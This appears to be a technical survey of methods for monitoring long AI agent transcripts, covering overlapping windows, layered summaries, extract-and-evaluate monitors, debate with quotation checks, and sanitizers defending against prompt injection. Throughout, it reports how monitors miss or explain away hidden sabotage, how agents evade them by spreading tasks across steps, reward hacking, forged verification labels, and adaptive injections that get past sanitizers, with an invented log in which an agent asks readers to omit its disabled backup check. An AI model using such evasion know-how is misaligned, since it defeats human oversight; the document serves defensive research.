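Splitting a transcript into windows lets the monitor read all of it. Meta's injection detector, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, reads at most 512 tokens at a time. In its documentation, Meta recommends splitting longer text and scanning the segments in parallel. One flagged window is usually enough to flag the whole text.

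Suppose a transcript has 10,000 words and the monitor reads 1,000 at a time. Without overlap there are 10 windows, and a 250-word passage at a random position has about a one in four chance of crossing a boundary, so that no window contains all of it. If each window repeats the last 250 words of the previous one, any passage of up to 250 words fits inside at least one window. For a transcript of N words, windows of w words and an overlap of v words, the number of windows is:

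n = 1 + (N − w)/(w − v), rounded up

Here that is 1 + 9,000/750 = 13 windows, so the monitor reads 30% more text than it would without overlap.

More windows also mean more chances for a false alarm. If the monitor flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless transcript split into n windows with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Transcript | Overlap | Windows | Chance of splitting a 250-word passage | Harmless transcripts flagged |
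|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | None | 10 | 25% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 words | 250 words | 13 | 0% | 12.2% |
| 100,000 words | None | 100 | 25% | 63.4% |
| 100,000 words | 250 words | 133 | 0% | 73.7% |

To bring the 13-window rate back to 1%, the operator would need a threshold at which the monitor flags only about 0.08% of harmless windows, which would also lower recall. The actual rates would probably be lower than in the table because the errors are not independent. A harmless transcript about computer security may trigger several false alarms while most others trigger none. The operator should therefore measure false positives on whole transcripts.

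Chen and colleagues tested non-overlapping windows on six guards. The table shows their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Text length | Undivided | 128-word windows | 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.8 | 78.2 |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 77.4 | 77.5 |

Splitting made little difference to the score on short texts but almost doubled it on the longest ones. False alarms did surprisingly little damage, given that a text of 32,768 words makes 256 windows of 128 words. One reason is that the researchers had discarded every passage of Wikipedia filler that a guard model flagged. Also, 58% of the test texts were harmful. Misconduct is much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false there.

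Splitting can also stop attacks that build up over a long text, such as many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples pushes a model towards a certain kind of answer. A guard called YuFeng-XGuard flagged only 10.6% of such prompts, mostly because the examples led it to answer in the wrong format. When it also read each prompt in separate windows, it flagged all of them, but the test included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

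### Evidence spread over many steps

Overlap can't help when the relevant steps are far apart. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team, and the agent starts by searching customer records. Reading the records and sending the team a summary are each reasonable, but together they can expose private data. If 5,000 words separate the two steps, no 1,000-word window contains both.

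*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this compositional evidence, and distinguishes it from sparse evidence, where a few bad steps sit among many harmless ones, and delayed evidence, where the consequences appear long after the cause. Windows work well for sparse evidence but can separate the parts of compositional or delayed evidence. In an example of delayed evidence from *ATBench* (2026), an agent reuses an identifier from early in the session to delete a membership without asking for confirmation. The deletion also affects 14 open support tickets. A monitor that reads only the last window sees the deletion but not where the identifier came from.

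Splitting a transcript at fixed lengths can separate a command from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a grader of agents' work that splits transcripts between steps where possible and carries a short memory from one batch to the next. The grader assesses quality, not safety, but a monitor could use the same method.

A monitor with such a memory has to decide what to remember before later steps show what matters. Hong and colleagues tested MAGE, a monitor that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads, on a benchmark of long conversations. Its score fell from about 78% to 55% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words. Their own system, TRACE, first reads the whole transcript and compresses it into 16 learned vectors (lists of numbers), then judges the raw text with the vectors as a guide. Its score fell only from about 79%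 to 76%, while a fine-tuned model that read the raw text without the vectors fell below 50%. But people can't read the vectors, which makes it harder to audit a verdict.

Tracking links between steps may help more than giving the monitor more history. Xu cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Monitors that received more of the history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes reduced successful evasion from 93% to 47%.

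### Summarizing in layers

Anthropic uses summaries to monitor computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the system in 2025:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world outcomes.
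2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
3. A human reviewer reads reports that indicate possible harm. If the reviewer agrees, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others.

The second layer can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test, but a long series of such requests may come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its list of harms did not specifically cover them.

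Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-layer summaries with the original interactions. Counting those with minor flaws, they rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These ratings don't measure how much misuse the whole system catches, and Sumers and colleagues don't report its recall. Reviewers open the originals only when a report looks bad, so they would normally miss misconduct that the summaries left out. To estimate how often that happens, Anthropic would also need to check the originals behind reports that look harmless.

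Layered summaries are better for detecting repeated behavior than rare combinations of details. Suppose each summary keeps a given minor detail 90% of the time (an invented figure). A click farm leaves the same detail in hundreds of interactions, so losing a tenth of them hardly matters. But if a plan is visible only when five details from separate interactions are combined, all five survive the first layer 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

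### Why a summary is riskier than a paraphrase

A paraphraser is supposed to restate everything, so comparing its output with the raw text can reveal omissions as errors. That comparison is less useful for a summarizer, which is supposed to omit almost everything. Going from 200,000 tokens to 400 removes 99.8% of the length, and by selecting what to keep, the summarizer in effect makes part of the monitor's decision. For example, if it omits a deleted backup as a routine detail, the monitor receives no record of the deletion.

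The same compression makes a summary a stronger defense against some attacks. Strange characters and senseless strings are unlikely to remain in the summary, and a few hundred tokens leave little room for a hidden message. But persuasive claims can remain, and may become more convincing. If the summary includes "the agent removed an obsolete test", it presents the agent's excuse as fact, and the monitor has no code to check it against. A better summary would attribute the claim that the test was obsolete to the agent and cite where the agent made it. A summarizer may also follow instructions in the text it reads, and Anthropic keeps its summarizer's exact prompt secret to make such attacks harder.

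### Extracting passages and judging those

Extract-and-evaluate monitoring shortens a transcript without rewording it. One model, the extractor, reads the full transcript and selects suspicious passages. A second, the evaluator, reads only those passages and gives a suspicion score.

The method was introduced in 2025 to address a problem with single monitors, which would often quote incriminating reasoning and then give it a low score, apparently because they had accepted the agent's justification. It passes the quotes to a second monitor for scoring. The pair was tested on Python tasks in which an agent also pursued a hidden side task. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and a 1% false-positive rate, recall on subtle side tasks was 18.2 points higher than with the next-best monitor. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 as the second monitor increased the advantage to 38.1 points. On obvious side tasks,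 the GPT-4.1-mini pair did no better than existing monitors.

Extracting passages removes much of the persuasive text around them, but the extractor still reads that text, and the evaluator can't judge what the extractor leaves out. For one side task, writing needlessly long code, the quotes often omitted the passages that revealed it. An empty selection is therefore weak evidence of innocence. The evaluator's prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes a warning that an empty evidence log does not prove a session safe.

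### Adding hints and exact tool calls

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested the method against more sophisticated attacks, using 1,037 transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 did system administration while secretly pursuing a goal such as stealing credentials or weakening a firewall. The dataset's creators had revised the attacks to look less suspicious to three monitors and had removed all the agent's reasoning.

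Ben-Levi and colleagues added hints to the transcripts from three sources:

- A program links steps that involve the same file or other resource. For example, an agent may write a file, make it executable much later and run it later still.
- Ordinary security scanners flag passwords, keys and risky commands.
- A model that reads only the user's request lists what the task allows, and a program compares each action with the list.

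For each step the extractor selects, the evaluator receives the exact tool call and its output along with the hints, so it can check the evidence itself instead of relying on the extractor's description.

The researchers tested six inexpensive monitor models and set each one's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 620 harmless transcripts. Adding hints to extract-and-evaluate raised recall for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest models and up to 8 for stronger ones. Qwen3.6-Flash reached 51.8% recall, so it still missed almost half of the attacks.

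They also had Claude Opus 5 classify 200 misses from each monitor without hints, and counted how many the same monitor caught with them.

| Reason for the miss without hints | Cases | Caught with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the attack | 621 | 24.0% |
| Noticed only part of it | 34 | 20.6% |
| Described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23.1% |
| Recognized the attack but scored it too low | 272 | 31.6% |

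With hints, the monitors rarely failed to notice an attack, but they still explained many attacks away or scored them too low. The transcripts contained none of the agent's reasoning, so the innocent explanations must have come from the commands and scripts or from the monitors themselves. Withholding an agent's reasoning therefore doesn't stop a monitor from explaining away the agent's attacks.

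A stronger evaluator helped more than a stronger extractor. The table shows recall at a 5% false-positive rate, with hints, on a smaller set of 200 malicious and 200 harmless transcripts.

| Extractor | Evaluator | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 51% |

A developer can therefore have a cheap model read the long transcript and spend more on the short selection. Averaging five runs of the evaluator raised Qwen3.6-Flash's recall from 51% to 60%. These figures are imprecise because, with 200 harmless transcripts, the threshold depends on the ten or so that look most suspicious.

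The attacks were not adapted to the hints. Most hints come from ordinary programs, so an agent can't persuade them to drop a warning, but one of the scanners has only sixteen rules for risky patterns. An agent that knew the rules could look for a harmful action that none of them covers, or split a harmful action into steps that the scanner doesn't link.

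## Word limits and checked quotations in debate transcripts

In debate, a method for overseeing AI systems, two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so a judge who couldn't answer the question alone may still recognize which side is right.

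Debate depends on both debaters trying to persuade the judge, so a sanitizer that removed persuasion would leave the judge with no debate to read. The sanitizer's job is therefore limited to exposing false evidence and stopping a debater from winning by writing more, without weakening either side's argument.

### From speech to transcript

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't. Each debate has three rounds, in which both sides write at the same time. A speech passes through these steps:

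1. The debater plans in a private scratchpad, which the program withholds from the judge and the opponent. It then writes a speech and puts tags around its quotations.
2. The program rejects any speech shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The strongest debaters need 16 acceptable versions of each speech, so the program requests 48. If fewer than 16 pass, it fills the gap with rejected ones, cutting those that are too long and marking the cut.
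3. The program searches the story for each quotation, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and labels it verified or unverified. A quotation without tags gets no label, and the judge has instructions not to trust it.
4. Another model picks the most persuasive version. It enters the transcript with its labels, and the opponent can read it in the next round.
5. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. AI judges read each debate twice, with the answers in opposite order, because some of them favor a particular position.

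Rejecting a speech that is too long and asking for another usually avoids the broken sentences that truncation causes, but the debater still has to leave something out.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used a similar quotation check for tasks with a source article. They told debaters to mark "passages" instead of "quotes", because models asked for quotes often looked only for dialogue. They stated the 150-word limit in the prompt but did not enforce it with a filter.

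### What string matching catches

Suppose a story contains this invented passage:

> "We are short of fuel," Ruiz told the crew. She was lying. The tank was half full, but she had heard the engineer's signal and would not leave him behind.

The question is why Ruiz turned the ship around. One debater argues, correctly, that she went back for the engineer. The other argues that she needed fuel.

| Quotation | Text the program searches for | Found? | Label |
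|---|---|---|---|
| "She had heard the engineer's signal" | `she had heard the engineers signal` | Yes | Verified |
| "The tank was nearly empty" | `the tank was nearly empty` | No | Unverified |
| "We are short of fuel" | `we are short of fuel` | Yes | Verified |

The program catches the altered quotation but passes the misleading one, because Ruiz did say those words and the debater only left out the next sentence.

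Matching can also reject an honest quotation. If the first debater shortened the last sentence to "She had heard the engineer's signal … she would not leave him behind", the program would drop the dots, search for the two halves side by side, and find no match, because the story has "and" between them. Ignoring punctuation can also make the program accept a misquotation. "No more ships came" would match a story that reads "No. More ships came."

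In a debate, the opponent can expose the misleading quotation by quoting "It was a lie." Consultancy, the method that both studies compare with debate, has no opponent to do this. A single model argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge asks it questions. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw key evidence out of the consultant, which often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that disproved it.

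### Why the program must write the labels

Debaters know what the label for a verified quotation looks like, because their instructions describe it and earlier speeches contain it. A debater could therefore add the label to an invented quotation, much as an attacker can forge the control tokens that mark who is speaking. To prevent this, the program should remove any labels from a debater's text before adding its own. It also has to check the finished speech, or the debater could change a quotation after it passed the check.

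Khan and colleagues describe how their program handles quotations that match, don't match or have no tags, but they don't mention forged labels. Since the program leaves untagged text unchanged, a forged label might reach the judge. The problem may never have arisen, because their debaters mostly followed prompts and weren't trained against the judge. A model trained to win debates would have more reason to forge labels.

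Unlike most other transforms, the quotation check can add evidence, because the program reads the story and the judge can't.

### Judge accuracy in the 2024 studies

Khan and colleagues gave judges two possible answers to each question, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

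An AI judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated against itself, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except Gemma answered better with debate than unaided. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

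When nothing was hidden from the judge, as in mathematics or logic questions, debate helped little or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate when it judged a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. In 11 of 12 failed debates on a logic task, this judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

### The 2026 studies of weak judges

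Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on 100 subtopics in science and technology, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each debater had three turns and was told to use at most 100 words in each. The debaters had no hidden source to quote, so the design didn't rely on checked quotations.

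Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The AI judges in this table had no beliefs written into their prompts.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
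| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for humans, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The human result is encouraging but modest. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. The AI judges were much more accurate to begin with, so most had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain why some got worse.

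Carro and colleagues also wrote true or false beliefs into the AI judges' prompts. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains, so the paper's title is too sweeping. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, a model may treat a belief in its prompt as an instruction, so this method imperfectly imitates a person with a mistaken opinion.

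*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a different form of debate. One model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The judge sees the problem and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct answers and one for recognizing wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

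| Debater and judge | Gain in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mainly because their judges accepted fewer wrong answers. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a correct answer, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an operator can measure both conditions before using debate.

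Training could change how debaters treat the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critique turn during training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns the judge's approval without doing the task properly. It contrasts this with a separate 2026 mathematics experiment in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. A quotation check wouldn't stop a critic that quotes a correct step accurately and then invents a flaw in it.

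### How much of the benefit comes from the processing

None of these studies isolates the effect of the word filter and the quotation check on accuracy. Khan and colleagues came closest, with several experiments that changed part of the process.

In one experiment, the debaters used only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding the debaters' own prose to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues think this suggests that quotation checking contributes more than argument on this task. But the arguments-only version removed the quotations along with their labels, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge would have been with the same quotations unlabeled.

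This result seems to conflict with the paper's main finding, that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. A possible explanation is that the more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, so selecting for persuasion may have improved the evidence as well as the prose.

Another experiment changed only the labels in debates on 150 questions. With an early version of the judge's prompt, removing the labels or marking one side's verified quotations as unverified made little difference. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to explain the labels more clearly and insist that the judge use them. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked as unverified and low when the right side's were. Labels therefore do little unless the judge also has clear instructions to use them.

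The relabeling shows that a judge can respond to labels, but it does not measure how often a correct label stops the judge from accepting a false quotation. It also does not count false quotations that the checking kept out of the transcript. There were probably some, because the debaters had been told that a program would check their quotations, and the model that picked the most persuasive speech was also shown the labels.

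The evidence on word limits is less direct. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo favored debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words over those who wrote 100, even when the longer arguments were worse. A shared limit reduces this advantage, but it doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate when both sides write the same amount. One experiment with human judges compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. Across all the human experiments with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, so length probably had no large effect on human accuracy.

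Elasky and colleagues went further and removed all the rebuttals, leaving only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, this made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who wants a verdict on a finished answer may therefore be able to skip most of the persuasive text. The result might not hold when the opening contains a misleading quotation that only a rebuttal can expose.

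None of these studies appears to have separated style from substance by paraphrasing debate speeches before judging. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of LLM judges outside debate, includes prompts that tell a model to restyle an answer, for example as concisely as possible, without changing its core meaning or correcting its errors. Researchers could apply such prompts to finished debates and show the same judge both versions, with and without labels. A faithful paraphrase would keep a misleading argument, but the comparison would show how much the wording affects the judge's decision. Quotations would have to stay unchanged to match the source.

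### Missing context and arguments that need length

A debater has at most 450 words across three speeches to argue about a story of roughly 5,000 words, so it has to choose its evidence well. Debaters often fail to do this. Khan and colleagues studied why human judges made mistakes in debates, allowing more than one cause per mistake.

| Contributing cause | Share of wrongly judged debates |
|---|---|
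| The correct debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| The correct debater didn't answer the opponent adequately | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly demonstrate the correct answer | 26% |
| The correct answer required large inferences from the text | 14% |

Some true claims have no sentence to quote. If a debater says that nobody in the story mentions fuel again, the judge would need the rest of the story to confirm it. That claim gets no label, while a quotation such as "We are short of fuel" is marked as verified. This difference could matter a great deal, because 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

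A word limit can also favor the side with the simpler story. A debater can allege a mistake in ten words, and the opponent may need a hundred to refute the claim. In the same survey, 56% of judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. More rounds might not help an AI judge, though. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy didn't improve with extra rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second.

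The program could restore some context by printing the sentences on either side of each verified quotation, without counting them towards the debater's limit. In the example, the judge would then see "It was a lie" even if the opponent overlooked it. This wouldn't help if the sentence that changes the meaning were ten pages away, and it would make the transcript longer.

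## Protecting the sanitizer and comparing raw with cleaned text

The program that checks quotations in a debate only compares strings, so no speech can persuade it. Paraphrasing and summarizing, however, need a language model, which reads the adversarial content before the monitor does. If the content misleads the sanitizer, the monitor may receive a false account that looks normal.

### Four ways a sanitizer model can fail

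Suppose a coding agent writes in its log: "I turned off the backup check. Error: 40 files were not copied." It then tells any reader to leave this step out of the record. A good sanitizer would remove only that instruction.

| Failure | What the monitor might receive |
|---|---|
| The sanitizer obeys the text | No mention of the backup check |
| It refuses to rewrite the text | "I can't help with that." |
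| It softens the text | "The agent adjusted the backup settings." |
| It invents something | "The agent turned off the check after the user approved." |

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate a model into carrying out an injected instruction while the model is removing it, a known weakness of this kind of defense.

Refusals by the sanitizer are easier to notice. The program that runs the sanitizer should treat a refusal as a failed transform and raise an alarm or fall back on the raw text, rather than pass the refusal message to the monitor as the agent's output. Harmful text probably triggers more refusals than harmless text, so ignoring them would mean missing some of the worst cases.

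A sanitizer can soften a text by following its instructions. *VIGIL* prompts its sanitizer to delete warnings, error messages and prohibitions, along with the entire sentence containing each one. That may suit descriptions of software tools, but in the example it would delete the report of the 40 missing files.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful text such a sanitizer can lose in *No More, No Less*. They gave agents tasks in which one file or command output contained both a necessary hint and an irrelevant instruction. One defense they tested, SIC (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025, *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*), rewrites text to remove instructions and stops the agent if any remain. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIC reduced how often the agent followed the irrelevant instruction from 65% of runs to 3%, but task completion fell from 36% to 1%. Mavali and colleagues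 attribute the drop in completion to the loss of the hints, though runs that SIC stopped early may account for part of it.

A sanitizer that invents content can make an agent look more careful than it was. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes an editor that removes unsafe steps from procedures that agents write for their own later use. The editor's prompt forbids adding confirmation steps, approval requirements or backups. Without that rule, the editor might add a safeguard that the agent never used.

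### Rules, classifiers and rewriters

Instructions in a text can't redirect a sanitizer that uses only fixed rules. Such a sanitizer also can't make up sentences, and it always treats the same text the same way. The sanitizer in *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses rules, with no model calls, to remove forged role headers and replace text that addresses the agent about its task with a placeholder. Such rules catch only the forms their authors anticipated, and broader rules damage ordinary text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that stripping a wide range of characters lowered attack success but greatly reduced usefulness, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. A monitor needs file paths to tell which files an agent changed.

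Some sanitizers use a trained model but let it only delete text. *CommandSans* (2025) trains a small classifier to find the words that give instructions to an AI system, and removes them. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells a small language model to follow any instruction in the text, but lets it write only one token, which is not passed on. It then measures how much weight the model gave each part of the text when writing that token, and deletes any passage whose weight exceeds a threshold. On one set of questions, this cut the success rate of a standard attack from 66% to 1%.

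Both methods look for instructions, so they would probably leave a false excuse in the text. They might also delete an agent's instructions to another agent, which could be the misconduct itself.

| Sanitizer | Can the text give it orders? | Can it invent text? | Can it handle new wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No | No | Poorly |
| Model that only deletes | Not usefully, though text can fool it | No | Partly |
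| Model that rewrites | Yes | Yes | Best of the three |

A sanitizer that knows the user's request can better decide what to remove. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) points out that deleting every command would discard harmless ones, so its filter reads the user's task along with the text. When the sanitizer serves a monitor, the operator has to supply the request from a trusted record, because the agent could misquote it.

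### Isolating the model that reads untrusted text

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an AI assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, such as email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

If the user asks for a summary of an email, the controller stores the email under a variable name. The quarantined model summarizes it, and the controller stores the summary under a second name. The privileged model receives only the summary's name, so it can have the controller display the summary without being exposed to any instructions in the email.

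A sanitizer can run in the same kind of quarantine, with no tools, no passwords and no way to change the stored raw text. Adversarial content that takes control of the sanitizer can then corrupt the cleaned copy but can't approve an action or erase the evidence.

The rest of the pattern doesn't fit a monitor, which has to read the text to judge it. Willison warns that a model's output can carry an injection to the next model in a chain. The monitor's instructions should therefore describe the cleaned copy as untrusted too.

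Willison makes an exception for answers that a program can check against a fixed list of categories. A quarantined sanitizer could fill in a form with questions such as "Did the agent turn off a check?" An injected sentence can't fit into a yes-or-no field. But adversarial content could still make the sanitizer answer no when the correct answer is yes, and the program would accept either answer. The form also makes the sanitizer do much of the judging that the monitor is supposed to do.

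### Checking the sanitizer's work

A fixed output format makes some failures easy to detect. The editor in *Practice Makes Unsafe* must return the complete edited text without commentary. A program checks the format, and a second audit looks for remaining risks. After two failed rounds, the system keeps the original and attaches the audit's evidence.

If the sanitizer may only delete text, a program can confirm that the cleaned text is the raw text with pieces missing. This check rules out invented wording, but not every false statement. Deleting "not" from "I did not run the tests" passes the check and reverses the meaning. Limiting the sanitizer to deleting whole sentences would prevent this, but more text would be lost.

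Rewritten text needs to be checked for changes in meaning. A program can compare numbers, file names and quotations in the two versions. A second model can then look for invented content by testing whether each cleaned sentence follows from the raw text, and for omissions by testing whether each raw sentence follows from the cleaned text. The operator has to exempt passages that the sanitizer was meant to remove from the omission test. The second model can also make mistakes, as the model that checked paraphrases for Pinneri and Louizos did.

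Mavali and colleagues' implementation of SIC also tests the sanitizer during use by adding a harmless instruction to each text before rewriting it. If that instruction is still there afterwards, the program treats the rewriter as compromised and stops. If the instruction is gone, the rewriter may still have missed a subtler one.

If the sanitizer and the monitor are different models, a single text is less likely to mislead both. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defense in which one model removes injections before another reads the text, and it allows both to be the same underlying model. Using one model for both is simpler but loses this advantage.

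### Rewriting under adaptive attack

Several studies have tested how well sanitizers protect agents against attackers who adapt to the sanitizer. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

| Defense | Attacks not adapted to it | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna-7B agent | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama 3 8B agent | 8% | 54% |
| PromptArmor | 8% | 75.5% |
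| Sanitizer that rewrites tool outputs | 0% | 30% |

The paraphrasing results come from *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025). The attacker had full access to the agent and the paraphraser, which were the same small model. Few outside attackers have that much access, so these figures are close to a worst case.

The other two results come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried standard attacks, then deceptive templates, then attacks that a language model with information about the defense revised for ten rounds. The adaptive column counts successful attacks from all three stages. Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the templates, before any revision. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think their sanitizer did better because it rewrites each tool output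 instead of detecting an injection and cutting it out.

In separate tests without attacks, that sanitizer lowered the share of tasks completed from 83% to 74%. Nine tasks got worse in at least two of three runs. Two of them failed because the sanitizer had removed necessary content, and seven because the agent made a mistake.

According to the SIC paper, a strong attacker can still succeed 15% of the time by describing a procedure without giving commands. A sanitizer that looks for commands may leave such a description in the text.

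Rewriting can also do poorly against attacks that weren't adapted to it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Rewriting the inputs lowered average attack success from 58.2% to 41.9%, while a plain warning in the agent's instructions lowered it to 14.3%. With rewriting, attack success rose by 2.5 and 4.9 points for two of the five models, but these increases could easily be chance because each model had at most 200 runs.

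None of these experiments had a monitor read the sanitizer's output. They show that adversarial content can get through a rewriter, but not how often it would then change a monitor's verdict.

### The order of the steps

If a sanitizer screens a text for injected instructions before decoding it, the monitor may receive instructions that no filter has checked. *Unvalidated Trust* therefore recommends treating decoded or transformed text as untrusted until the system has classified it again. Paraphrasing too early destroys evidence, because a paraphraser normally writes in ordinary characters. A later check for zero-width spaces will then find none, even if the raw text had hundreds.

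An order that avoids both problems is:

1. Save the raw text.
2. Count invisible characters, mixed alphabets and forged control tokens, and log the results.
3. Decode and normalize the text until it stops changing.
4. Screen it for instructions to the reader.
5. Withhold the parts that the monitor shouldn't see.
6. Reword or shorten the rest.
7. Normalize and screen the sanitizer's output.

Withholding comes before rewording because a paraphraser that reads an agent's excuse may include the excuse in its account of what the agent did. The last step is necessary because a language model can copy a control token into its output or translate an encoded instruction that the decoder missed.

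### Keeping a record of what was removed

The log should record each removed passage, its position, and the version of the rule or model that removed it. In the cleaned copy, a placeholder can show the monitor where text was removed. Before inserting placeholders, the sanitizer should delete any imitations from the raw text, or the agent could pass off its own omissions as the sanitizer's.

A record of removals can also inform later decisions. *SPILLWAY* keeps the passages that its instruction rules remove. If the system refuses a target that appeared in one of those passages, that target never reaches the system's judge.

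A note can sometimes replace removal. Task Shield, another defense that Mavali and colleagues tested, leaves the text intact and lists the instructions that seem unrelated to the user's task. With GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the share of runs in which the agent followed the irrelevant instruction from 65% to 7%, while task completion fell only from 36% to 33%. The result did not hold for the other two models tested.

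The log contains adversarial content. *Unvalidated Trust* warns that stored text can re-enter a system without a new check, so an AI model that investigates an alarm needs the same protection as the monitor.

### Combining two verdicts

In dual-view checking, the monitor judges the raw and the cleaned text in separate calls. If both versions were in one prompt, adversarial content in the raw text could influence the verdict on the cleaned text.

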